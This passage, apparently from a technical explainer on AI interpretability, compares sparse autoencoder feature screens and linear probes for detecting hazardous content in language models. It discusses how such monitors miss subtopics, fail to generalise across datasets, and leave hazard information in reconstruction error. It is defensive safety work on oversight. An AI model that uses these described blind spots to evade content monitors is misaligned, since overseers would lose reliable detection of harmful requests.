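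Goodfire's dictionary had 32,768 features, only eight times the number of dimensions. The researchers expect larger dictionaries to split features more and to generalise worse from small training sets, but did not test this. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to their probes.

Lamsiyah and colleagues say studies disagree partly because they use different baselines, with some positive results coming from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. They add that baselines can't explain every difference, because the studies also vary in their models, data and feature selection methods.

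Probes trained on raw activations can also fail. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The study attributes this to superficial patterns in the training data, the kind of cue that Smith and colleagues had removed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is more encouraging. Probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on two successors of the model they were trained on, although the direction had rotated by up to 35°. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work well on another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

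A probe therefore avoids fragmentation but still depends on its labelled texts. The auditor should test both the probe and the screen on subtopics left out of training.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results concern only tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and then acts on it, such as detection, steering and unlearning. An SAE starts at a disadvantage in these tasks because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it plans a rhyme. For these tasks, an SAE supplies enough candidates to be useful, in a list short enough to search.

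Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly, without using the feature again. In detection, every text that contains the concept but does not activate the feature is an error. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for tasks involving known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider those tasks more important.

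A hazard screen falls between the two, because the auditor knows the general subject but not all its special cases, and wants the dictionary to reveal them. The argument about later checks applies only to wrongly flagged features, since reading their texts will expose the mistake. If the screen never flags a feature, the auditor won't know to check it. The dictionary can suggest subtopics that the auditor had not considered, but it can't show that the list of subtopics is complete.

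Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in overseeing what a model does when no labelled data isolate that behaviour, as when people use their judgement to remove irrelevant features from a classifier. He also thinks that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

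For an auditor with a good probe, the screen is most useful for setting the order in which people review unlabelled features, with no alignment threshold below which a feature is assumed safe. The search for missed texts gives a better order than alignment does. The auditor runs the probe over a large collection of text and ranks features by their average contribution fᵢ(dᵢ·h) on the passages where the probe fires. A fragment with weak alignment but strong activations would then appear near the top. This method requires running the model, which the decoder screen does not, and it can only find features for subtopics that the collection contains and the probe detects. The same contributions also help explain individual alarms.

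### What a passed screen supports

A feature that passes the screen because its alignment is below the threshold adds little along h per unit of activation. It could still add a lot by firing strongly, so the auditor should also record its largest contribution over a large sample of text. If a feature with an alignment of 0.05 never fires above 3 in that sample, it adds at most 0.15, compared with 1 for a text that expresses the parent concept at full strength. Even if a feature's alignment and largest contribution are both small, its specific content could still be harmful.

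An auditor cannot draw a conclusion about a family of features by clearing each one individually, because features that each align weakly with the hazard direction can align strongly with it together. If the family's joint alignment is also no higher than that of comparable random families, the auditor has some evidence that its features do not together span the hazard direction. This evidence does not extend to related features that the grouping left out. A text may also be harmful even if no feature in the family activates on it, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, information can be present when the feature expected to carry it is inactive.

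The screen does not examine the reconstruction error. An auditor can measure how much of the known direction h is in the error by computing e·h as a share of x·h on texts where the probe fires. A small share means the dictionary rebuilds most of that direction on those texts. But h may not be the only direction that carries the hazard, so the auditor should also train a new probe on the error alone and test it on new subtopics. If the new probe works well, the error contains information about the hazard, even if every feature in the dictionary has passed the screen. A similar classifier worked well in Anthropic's study of prompts about biological weapons.
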